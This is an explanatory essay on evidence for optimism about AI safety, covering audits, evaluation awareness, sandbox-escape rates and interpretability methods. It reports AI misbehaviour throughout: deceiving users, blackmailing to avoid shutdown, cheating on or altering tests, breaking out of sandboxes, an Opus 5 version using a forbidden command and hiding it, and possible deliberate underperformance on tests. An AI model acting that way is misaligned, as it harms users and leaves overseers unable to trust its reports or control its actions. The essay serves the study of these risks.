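# Documented reasons for optimism about AI safety, and how far they reach

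## Why some researchers became more hopeful

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. The field grew up around the expectation that people would find it very hard to align a machine more capable than themselves, and might get only one attempt. Around the turn of 2026, several researchers who had held that view, or had taken it seriously, explained publicly why they now thought the danger was smaller, while others who looked at the same systems stayed worried.

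### How developers make a language model

These systems are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. In pretraining, a neural network goes through trillions of words of text, most of it written by people, and predicts each word from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable. The network gradually learns grammar, facts, and a good deal about how people reason and what they approve of.

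Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task, a checker scores the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. RL on mathematics and programming produced the "reasoning models" of 2024 and 2025, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute a growing share of recent gains in ability to post-training techniques.

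RL rewards what the checker measures, which may differ from what the developer wanted. A model can exploit this difference, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model told to fix a program can alter the tests so that the broken program passes.

### What loss of control would mean

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This could happen passively, if people hand over more and more decisions until they cannot follow them well enough to intervene, or actively, if a system works around or resists human oversight. Active loss of control worries researchers most because, whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, gathers resources and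 avoids interference. Alignment would prevent this, but good enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned system under control.

Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025, covering eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws, and they gave no probability. None of the studies came close enough to real use for the raters to be confident that its results would hold there. This is a problem for optimists too, because if artificial tests are a poor guide to bad behaviour in the world, they are also a poor guide to good behaviour.

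### The fear of the 2010s

In the 2010s the most striking AI systems played games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played millions against itself, and surpassed the earlier AlphaGo, which had learned from human play. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) recalls that such systems suggested a route to general AI in which agents would be trained from scratch in many games and simulated worlds. These agents would be good at surviving and winning but know little about human values. People would then have to convey those values through a score, and nobody knew how to write one. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known figures in AI, were still debating in 2019 whether a machine could ever understand human values.

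A crude score would be harmful, because a strong optimiser tends to raise it in ways its designers never wanted. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a version of this worry that also applies to language models. Training might leave a system with a messy set of inhuman drives that happen to earn reward, and these might lead to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or meets situations unlike those in its training.

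The timing of these problems made them frightening. Engineers normally learn from failure, but they would have no chance to do so if a system overpowered them. Tests on weaker versions would not show whether a stronger one was safe, since a weak system with bad aims can't act on them and may have reason to hide them. If capability rose in a sudden leap, the first dangerous model would also be the first real test. Many people who worked on the problem therefore believed that alignment had to succeed at the first attempt.

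### What weakened it

Pretraining on human text changed the problem of teaching values. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth estimated about a 10% chance that ordinary AI progress would produce aligned systems without special effort. His argument depended on whether a powerful enough learner would pick up human values from its data without being explicitly taught them. Language models did learn a great deal from human text. Leike, a long-standing alignment researcher then at OpenAI, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that they were very helpful to alignment because they "know so much about humans".

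In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a written dialogue with Vals from January 2026, the British-based researcher David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) suggests that specifying a decent set of values takes a vast amount of information, perhaps gigabits. Someone who started with a blank network and used only reinforcement learning would have almost no chance of supplying that much information through a score. A pretrained network already has it, so post-training only has to point to it.

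A model can know what people value without acting on it, just as a con artist understands honesty. The argument therefore also requires that training can reliably bring out the good conduct the model already has a concept of. Some support comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code and found that it also began to praise Hitler. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple infers that good and bad conduct lie along a single direction inside such models, so training in one virtue should improve the others. That may be right, but the experiment only showed bad conduct spreading after a little careless training.

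The fear about timing eased because capability has arrived in steps, through many successive frontier models (the most capable general models at a given date), and developers have been able to correct faults found in one model in the next. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly a researcher at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, expects this to last. Transformer quotes him as writing that new models cost too much, and improve too slowly during training, for any one of them to leap beyond everyone's reach. He also expects each aligned model to help supervise the next. Even Robins (2026), a blogger whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year, grants in *My P(doom) is 17.42%* that the risks now look more likely to emerge gradually than all at once.

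Gradual progress helps only if corrections keep up with it. Rinehart (2026) defends trial and correction as the normal way societies become safer in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, but leaves open whether corrections will keep up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, doubts there is time for enough attempts. Leike himself expects that progress may speed up as AI systems take over more of AI research, leaving little time for correction.

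### The warning signs of early 2025

Researchers look for faults in a model in several ways. In red-teaming, they try to make it fail or misbehave. They may use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it has learned to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. In automated auditing, one AI model probes the model being tested and another scores the results. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, often through its activations, the numbers it produces while processing an input. Some researchers also build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, to test whether their methods can find or fix it. Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a report released with a new model, and may also let outside assessors test their models or check their safety claims.

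*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes bad behavior in early 2025 by models that were among the first to go through large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests. OpenAI's o1 deceived at high rates in evaluations, and its successor o3 lied a lot. Most models of that generation were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, though the company removed most of this behavior before release.

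Leike gives no figures for the list, and he had by then moved to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. But Dalrymple is at least as critical of o3, calling it "a pathological liar". He blames too much RL in proportion to other training. If training rewards a model for passing tests, and deception sometimes passes them, training strengthens deception. This was a small-scale version of what researchers had feared in the 2010s, and it had come back with the technique that developers were about to scale up. Leike, an optimist since at least 2022, became nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic.

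### Who changed their minds

By January 2026 Leike thought the memo had aged badly. Anthropic's automated audits had shown misbehaviour falling from one generation of models to the next, and fairly simple additions to the training data had corrected particular faults. He also argues that people need only build a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a vastly superior intelligence themselves.

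Dalrymple's view changed much more. In January 2026, while he was a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency running work on containing AI that nobody could trust, he cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, Transformer reports. The lower estimate holds even if alignment research makes no further progress. He has since left the agency and now puts the figure below 5%. He explains the change in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a dialogue with Alfour. As a young man he believed that a very intelligent machine would also be wise. Systems like AlphaGo Zero persuaded him that strategic skill could come without morals. He still thinks it can, but he now believes that the most efficient way to acquire such skill involves learning nearly every human concept, including moral ones.

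His evidence is mainly his own long conversations with successive models, and he admits that he cannot pass it on to anyone else. Gabriel Alfour, who took the other side in the dialogue, answered that models regularly lie to him, that their moral opinions shift with the wording of the question, and that people who talk to them for hours tend to get their own ideas back. Dalrymple agreed that even in 2026 models often try to deceive their users. He calls the remaining 5–8% risk unacceptable. That estimate covers only extinction, and he does not think recognisably human institutions should keep control of the far future, so readers can learn little from it about whether people will stay in charge.

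Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The month before, in *Alignment will happen by default* (2025), he had made a case that outsiders can check more easily, because it rests largely on published experiments. In one, by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, a simulated trading agent acted on an insider tip and then hid that it had done so. Garriga-Alonso thinks the scenario hinted that the managers wanted this. The rate of the behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the standing instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on a model's activations and rewarded the model for satisfying it, which cut the rate of lies from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso adds that reward hacking had been rarer than he expected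 from so much reinforcement learning.

Garriga-Alonso thinks the main objection is that the models were still too weak to seize power and so had no occasion to try. He replies that they were also too weak to hide such plans in their chains of thought, where nobody had found any. Readers of the post pushed back with less dramatic failures. One described a model that made up quotations from a document it could not read, which led to a long argument over whether this was lying or mere error. Another cited the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which reports that the model cheated 35% of the time when given impossible programming tasks, although its instructions told it to report the problem instead. This second example is harder to reconcile with his reading of the trading experiment, that models behave once they know what people want.

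Others remain far from reassured, and three changes of mind are too few to show what the field as a whole thinks. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) cannot see how the probability of extinction could be below 25% on the present course. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) reports that its author's estimate of the risk fell, mainly because of how language models turned out, but it also puts the work at only 10–20% done and doubts that it will be finished in time.

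### Four questions for any reported success

Disagreements like these are hard to settle by debating overall probabilities. Particular results are easier to judge, mostly by asking four questions.

1. Who measured it? Developers have the best access to their own models and also sell them. Leike's reassurance rests largely on Anthropic's tests, many of them of Anthropic's models.
2. Did they compare it with anything? A 5% rate of lying means little until one knows that the rate was 25% without the training. An earlier model, an untreated copy or a human can serve as the baseline.
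3. Could the model have known that it was in a test? Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common. A model that behaves well because it has spotted the test may behave differently in use.
4. Does the method need humans who can understand the model's work? People can still read and check most of what models produce, which is why Leike describes present alignment work as being "on easy mode". With a superhuman model, one whose work in a field is too advanced for human experts to check directly, any method that depends on such reading may stop working.

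## Misbehaviour scores that fell between model generations

The results that reassured Leike came from automated auditing. Anthropic introduced its auditing agent in the Claude 4 system card in May 2025. Its later system cards include the same kind of audit, so there are now about eighteen months of results to compare.

### How an audit works

An audit begins with a scenario, a written description of a situation in which a model might behave badly. Leike's examples in *Alignment is not solved* are a shopping assistant on the dark web and a model that will soon be shut down unless it harms people. The developer gives the description to an auditing model, which acts out the situation and tries to get the model being tested, called the target, to misbehave.

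The auditing model writes everything the target receives. In the shutdown scenario, it might assign routine office work, let the target find a message about its replacement, and then offer a way to prevent this that would hurt someone. It reads each reply before choosing its next move, so a target that refuses a blunt request may get a subtler one.

When the session ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores the target on conduct such as deceiving the user or helping with a crime. The developer averages the scores over all sessions and compares the average with an earlier model's. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes about 3,200 sessions for each model, based on about 1,600 scenarios written mostly by hand. The judge scored several dozen kinds of conduct. Across the whole assessment, human experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts,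 and only AI models read the rest.

### The fall in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Leike reports that Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, was "a lot more aligned" than either, and that Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, improved on it again. OpenAI's and Google's models also became more aligned around that time, and he rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as aligned as Opus 4.5. That comparison is useful because OpenAI presumably did not train GPT-5.2 to do well on Anthropic's audit. Leike calls the audit very imperfect but the best measure available, and says that fixed sets of test questions and users' impressions showed the same trend.

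Leike draws his main lesson from agentic misalignment, which means harmful acts by a model carrying out a task on its own, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made some examples of good conduct for the model to imitate, new situations for it to practise on in reinforcement learning, and artificial data for the reward model, which scores answers during that training. The rate of agentic misalignment fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and was still at that level when he wrote in January 2026.

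One of the most alarming findings of early 2025 took few resources to fix. However, Anthropic aimed the new data at the behaviour the test measures. The score of zero is good evidence that the models learned not to blackmail people in situations of that kind, but weaker evidence about how they would act in a conflict nobody had thought to include. Leike also points out that it would be "pretty easy" to use the same technique to make a malicious Claude that was just as clever.

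### The record in 2026

The next large improvement came with Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations for security work. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of its system card, reports average scores of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and about 1.05 for cooperation with misuse, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Averages like these can hide rare but serious failures. An average of 1.4 could mean that the model often did something slightly wrong, or, in the extreme case, that about 4% of sessions got the worst possible score and the rest were perfect.

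Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin. In the same card, according to *Section 4a* of that summary, it also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Both can be true, because expected harm depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much damage it does each time. If misbehaviour becomes half as common but three times as harmful, the expected harm rises by half. The commentary *Claude Mythos* adds that people will give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that models across the field have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

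Progress was also uneven. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June and did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. In July, Opus 5 did better overall than Mythos 5 and the other recent models compared, and it cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested. It also behaved recklessly much less often. But it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5. Compared with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, it made up slightly more factual claims, wrote reasoning that was harder to follow, and seemed better able to undermine oversight.

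Anthropic found some of Opus 5's faults outside the audit. It used other models to summarise about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training, and found many in which the model gave a confident answer that its own reasoning did not support. In one, Opus 5 guessed the answer to a visual puzzle about folding a cube because the puzzle looked familiar, then told the user that only this option made the diagonals line up, although it had never checked them. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal records. Mythos 5 pointed out that the audit barely covered situations in which Opus 5 directs other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that it sometimes passed on their claims without verifying them.

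In July Anthropic had rated the overall alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low". By 1 September, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), it had raised its rating to "low", citing recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents happened outside the audit, despite good audit scores, and the company changed its assessment only after they occurred.

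The clearest improvement since then comes from a simpler test, which counts one kind of forbidden act. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment that is supposed to contain whatever a model does inside it. It then set them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of tasks in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

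| Model | Tasks in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by a factor of more than twelve in the five months between the release of Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. The biggest drop came after Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training and added monitoring to it, a change it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but the figures do not show what caused the drop. At 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 still went outside in more than 50 of the tasks.

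The commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes "noticeable slippage" in the newest model on some measures covering harmful requests, although most scores remained very high. Its author suspects that the marking scheme often penalised the model for correct responses. Mythos 5.2 was also more able to act covertly, but not enough for Anthropic to abandon its argument that the risk was low.

This record covers only one company. OpenAI and Google test their models in their own ways, so Leike's verdict on GPT-5.2 does not automatically apply to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI's mix of automated tests and expert red-teaming, and Google's separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities. The other available evidence about Astra is not encouraging. David Robinson, who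 led the writing of its system card, has resigned from OpenAI and says that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a commentary on his resignation, interprets the card itself as a warning that things are badly wrong, and considers it too early to assess Argon.

### What a better score means

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The paper recommends ways to design, run and report such tests, and describes several ways a good score can mislead.

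One way to measure safety is to count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, but it would fail a person in crisis who needed a kind reply and directions to human help. In biology or computer security, a good model should likewise help with legitimate questions and withhold only the details that would enable harm. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

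Tests that use single questions can miss the harmful help that people often get out of a model gradually, over a conversation. Kumari retells one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent, but the conversation as a whole turns out to be preparation for a romance scam. Anthropic has one model play the user, lets the conversation develop, and fails the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is a much stricter standard than grading single answers. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations.

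The format of a test can change the result. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, mentions the order of the answers and whether questions are multiple-choice or open. A fall of a few tenths of a point between two models may therefore mean little unless the developer kept everything else the same and reported the statistical uncertainty.

Automated audits avoid the problem of relying on single questions because the auditing model can keep pressing for many turns. But they depend heavily on the judge, and Anthropic warns that AI judges can overlook harmful information, favour long answers, or prefer models from their own company. For example, a judge may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic recommends checking judges against human experts.

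Anthropic tested its judges for favouritism. According to *Section 4b* of the Mythos Preview card summary, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that a Claude model had written the transcript, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism. Favouritism towards the Claude name is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement. But the judge and the target might share a mistaken idea of what counts as misbehaviour, and a test that changes only the name on the transcript would not reveal it. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of AI judges in safety training, found that such judges share a blind spot and argues for audits that do not rely on them.

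### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness could distort the scores however good the judge is. It is easy to spot when the model writes in its chain of thought that the situation looks like a test. But a model can also recognise a test without writing this down, so researchers look for signs of recognition in the activations. If they find the pattern that accompanies it, they can weaken that pattern and rerun the test. Any rise in misbehaviour then gives an estimate of how much the good conduct depended on the model knowing it was being tested.

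Leike says that Anthropic used internal methods to estimate the effect of evaluation awareness on its models. While developing Opus 4.5, the company also found a set of training data that caused a lot of this awareness, and removed it. The finished model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If awareness had been suppressing bad behaviour, misbehaviour should have risen as awareness fell. Leike concludes that awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the progress Anthropic has made. This is encouraging, though he does not say what else changed in the training, and he says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

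Since then, evaluation awareness has mostly increased. It measured about 30% higher in the audit of Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, although *Automated Behavioral Audit* attributes this more to how the model phrased its refusals than to any change in its reasoning. Opus 5 voiced suspicions of being tested less often than other recent models, and Anthropic does not know why. The 5.2 models then voiced them more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

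Anthropic also uses interpretability tools to measure evaluation awareness. An investigating model examines each audit transcript with these tools, and a judge decides whether recognition of a test affected something the target did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results: 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it assumes that nobody can get hurt in a simulation.

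Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the share of tasks in which the model went outside the sandbox fell from 21% to 3.3%. The share of audit transcripts affected by the model's awareness of being tested rose only from 35% to 36%, so a rise in awareness is unlikely to explain most of the fall. This gives some reason to think that the improvement in the sandbox test was real. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different tests and a model might have recognised the sandbox tasks more easily than the audits.

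A model can also act as if it were being tested when it is not. While Anthropic was monitoring its own use of Opus 5, a nearly finished version of the model fetched a web page with a command that its instructions had forbidden. It convinced itself that this was an exception to the rule and did not tell the user. Anthropic's interpretability tools suggested that the model was considering how a grader might see its actions, although it was not in training, and that it had some internal sense that they were deceptive. Training seems to have taught the model to think about graders, but in this case doing so did not make it follow its instructions.

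Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company worries that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities in order to be released or monitored less. More realistic tests would help, but the company admits that its ways of measuring awareness are also imperfect.

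### How much a clean result rules out

A model that never misbehaves in 300 test runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate above zero. If it misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly calculate the value of *p* above which a clean record would be less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, which they call the rule of three.

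If a model completes 300 runs without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1% (3/300). A model that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time. A rate below 1% could still mean up to 10,000 failures in a million comparable actions, and companies run their models on that scale.

If the model recognised half of the runs as tests, those runs may not show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. That would leave 150 useful runs. The limit for unrecognised situations would double to 3/150, or 2%, which allows up to 20,000 failures in a million.

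An audit on Anthropic's scale gives a tighter limit. If a certain kind of misbehaviour never appeared in 3,200 independent sessions, the upper limit on its rate would be about 0.09%, or a little over 900 in a million. But the sessions come from only about 1,600 scenarios, and if the two sessions for each scenario always turned out alike, the limit would be about 0.19%. Many scenarios also give the target no opportunity for a particular act. If only 100 sessions offered any chance of blackmail, for instance, and none occurred, the rate could still be as high as 3%. Leike does not say how many runs produced the "essentially 0" for agentic misalignment, so readers cannot work out the limit. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million actions, a developer would need about three million runs without a failure.

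All these limits apply to situations like the ones in the test. Auditors choose difficult situations, so a model may fail far less often in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. That could still be up to 100 outputs in a million, and it includes only the attempts that the monitoring detected.

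### Whether models have learned the tests

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises the broader objection that companies report progress on various measures of alignment, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those measures. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models and investigates incidents, and wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence.

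The simplest version of this problem is contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data. Anthropic's November paper recommends fresh and varied tests to prevent it. According to the Opus 5 system card, none of the evaluations in the alignment assessment share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with the training, except where Anthropic clearly says otherwise. Many also cover behaviour that the training did not directly target. This makes it unlikely that Opus 5 did well just by remembering particular scenarios.

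It does not fully meet Cotra's objection, because a score can influence training without any shared scenarios. Leike says the audits have been useful in guiding Anthropic's work on alignment. If a company tries several fixes and keeps only those that improve the audit results, it will gradually favour models that do well in audits. Some will do well because they behave better, others because they are better at recognising audits. Anthropic says it guarded against a related danger when it added monitoring to its training after the summer's incidents, by adjusting the new classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it.

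Behaviour in real work offers a partial check on the audit, and for Opus 5 the result was mixed. Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5 in the audit and was reckless less often there. But in Anthropic's internal use, the only setting outside constructed tests where Anthropic could compare the two models, Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 did. This does not prove that the audit was misleading, because the rates are very low and the two models may have done different work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure that results are very informative beyond the settings in which researchers obtained them.

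The objection is hardest to answer for a model that is deliberately deceptive. Reading the Claude 4 system card, the blogger nostalgebraist kept wondering whether the results would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. He strongly doubted that it was, but said that little of his confidence came from the card's evidence. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes the lack of significant scheming so far as somewhat reassuring, because it lets developers use models to monitor other models. If models began to scheme significantly, alignment would be hard even to measure, since models already know a good deal about their own situation. A critic whose piece was published by Redwood Research is unsure whether developers using only present methods could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now.

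## Reading the inside of large models

An audit evaluates a model by its behavior, and a deceptive model might behave exactly like an honest one, though the two should still differ internally. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can record every activation it produces, so interpretability researchers have complete data on the networks they study, but they still have to work out what the activations mean.

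### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A neuron in one of these networks is a small calculation that multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier neurons by learned weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Researchers say it fires when this result is large. To find out what a neuron detects, they collect the inputs that make it fire most strongly and look for what those inputs share.

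Early researchers hoped to find that each neuron represented one concept. Some neurons appeared to, but many fired for seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, fired for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives an obvious reason why this might happen: a network may have to keep track of more features of its input than it has neurons, which it could do by using combinations of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would see it fire for both cats and chairs and couldn't make sense of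 it.

Three neurons form only three pairs, so this small network gains nothing by using a pair for each concept, but a hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs. Researchers call this way of packing concepts together superposition. It works as long as few concepts are present at once. If a sentence mentions a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, as if it had also mentioned bread.

### How a sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts

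A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo the packing. It rewrites the first network's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. Researchers call the entries in the list "features" and hope that each one stands for a single concept.

If x is the list of activations, the encoder computes the features f:

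f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

Wₑ is a table of learned weights, bₑ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then produces x̂, its reconstruction of x:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the pattern of activations that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts all these weights and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

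The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the features, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a network has only two activations but uses them for three concepts, with the patterns cat = (1, 0), chair = (−0.5, 0.87) and bread = (−0.5, −0.87). The patterns point in three evenly spaced directions. A text about cats produces x = (2, 0). An encoder that measures how well x matches each pattern gets 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the cat pattern by 2 and recovers x exactly.

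The features (3, 1, 1) would also recover x exactly, because the three patterns cancel out when added in equal amounts. Only the sparsity penalty separates the two descriptions. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1), so training favours (2, 0, 0), in which only "cat" is present.

The method has drawbacks even here. If cat and chair are both present at strength 1, this encoder identifies the right two concepts but gives each a strength of 0.5, which leaves a reconstruction error of 0.25. The penalty also pulls every feature towards zero, so for the cat text the loss is smallest when the cat feature is 1.95 rather than 2. Real autoencoders likewise lose part of the information in the activations, and they lose more when the penalty is stricter.

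The first results were exciting. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how researchers trained a tiny 512-neuron network to predict text, then trained autoencoders on it with between about 2,000 and 100,000 features. The researchers couldn't make sense of the individual neurons, but many of the features seemed to stand for one specific thing, such as God.

The September 2026 guide describes how these hopes faded. Methods that had worked on tiny networks failed on real language models, and different teams mapping the same model found different features. The "God" feature might turn out to fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text unrelated to religion. Autoencoders applied to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those applied to trained networks. A list of sensibly labeled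 features was therefore weak evidence that anyone had found the parts a network actually computes with.

### DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Its larger aim was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, using a network's weights to recover the whole procedure it follows. In December 2025 the team announced that it had dropped this aim. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would instead pick problems that matter for safety and check its progress on current models.

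*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's statement of its new strategy, describes what went wrong with the autoencoders. The researchers had mostly measured reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. They reduced it, but they could not tell how small it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, and six months of this work taught them little about whether the approach would succeed.

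The team learned more from practical tasks. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one thing in a model's activations, such as signs of a harmful request. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a model. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found autoencoders no better for suppressing it than a direction in the activations calculated from a single pair of prompts. The suppression raised the model's measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary on the field, mentions a similar result on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in models and steering them, where autoencoders did worse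 than even simple methods.

The team had broader reasons too. Some of the reconstruction error showed no sign of going away. Networks also repair themselves: when a researcher disables one part to study it, other parts may compensate, so the experiment can mislead. Models had meanwhile begun to write long chains of thought and use tools over many steps, which most existing techniques could not handle. Nanda told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

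He still expects useful results from partial understanding. The team thinks that probes can serve as cheap monitors, and that researchers can explain why a model deceived someone or resisted shutdown by studying its internals. It regards autoencoders as a good way to find things nobody thought to look for. For example, autoencoders had helped show that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or place. The team advises researchers to try the simplest method first, which may just mean reading the chain of thought, and does not rule out full reverse-engineering given enough time.

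Practical tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceived people more subtly.

The change drew mixed reactions in the Alignment Forum comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. One reader argued that researchers rarely know in advance what a great discovery will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by what it would deliver within ten years. Another answered that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that these can reduce the risk from AI substantially. A third, who had doubted the field for years, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

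Both sides accept that the original goal was far off, which limits how much interpretability can support the case for optimism. Researchers can find a fault with only a partial understanding of a model, but they would need a nearly complete one to show that no faults remain.

### The words a model is ready to say

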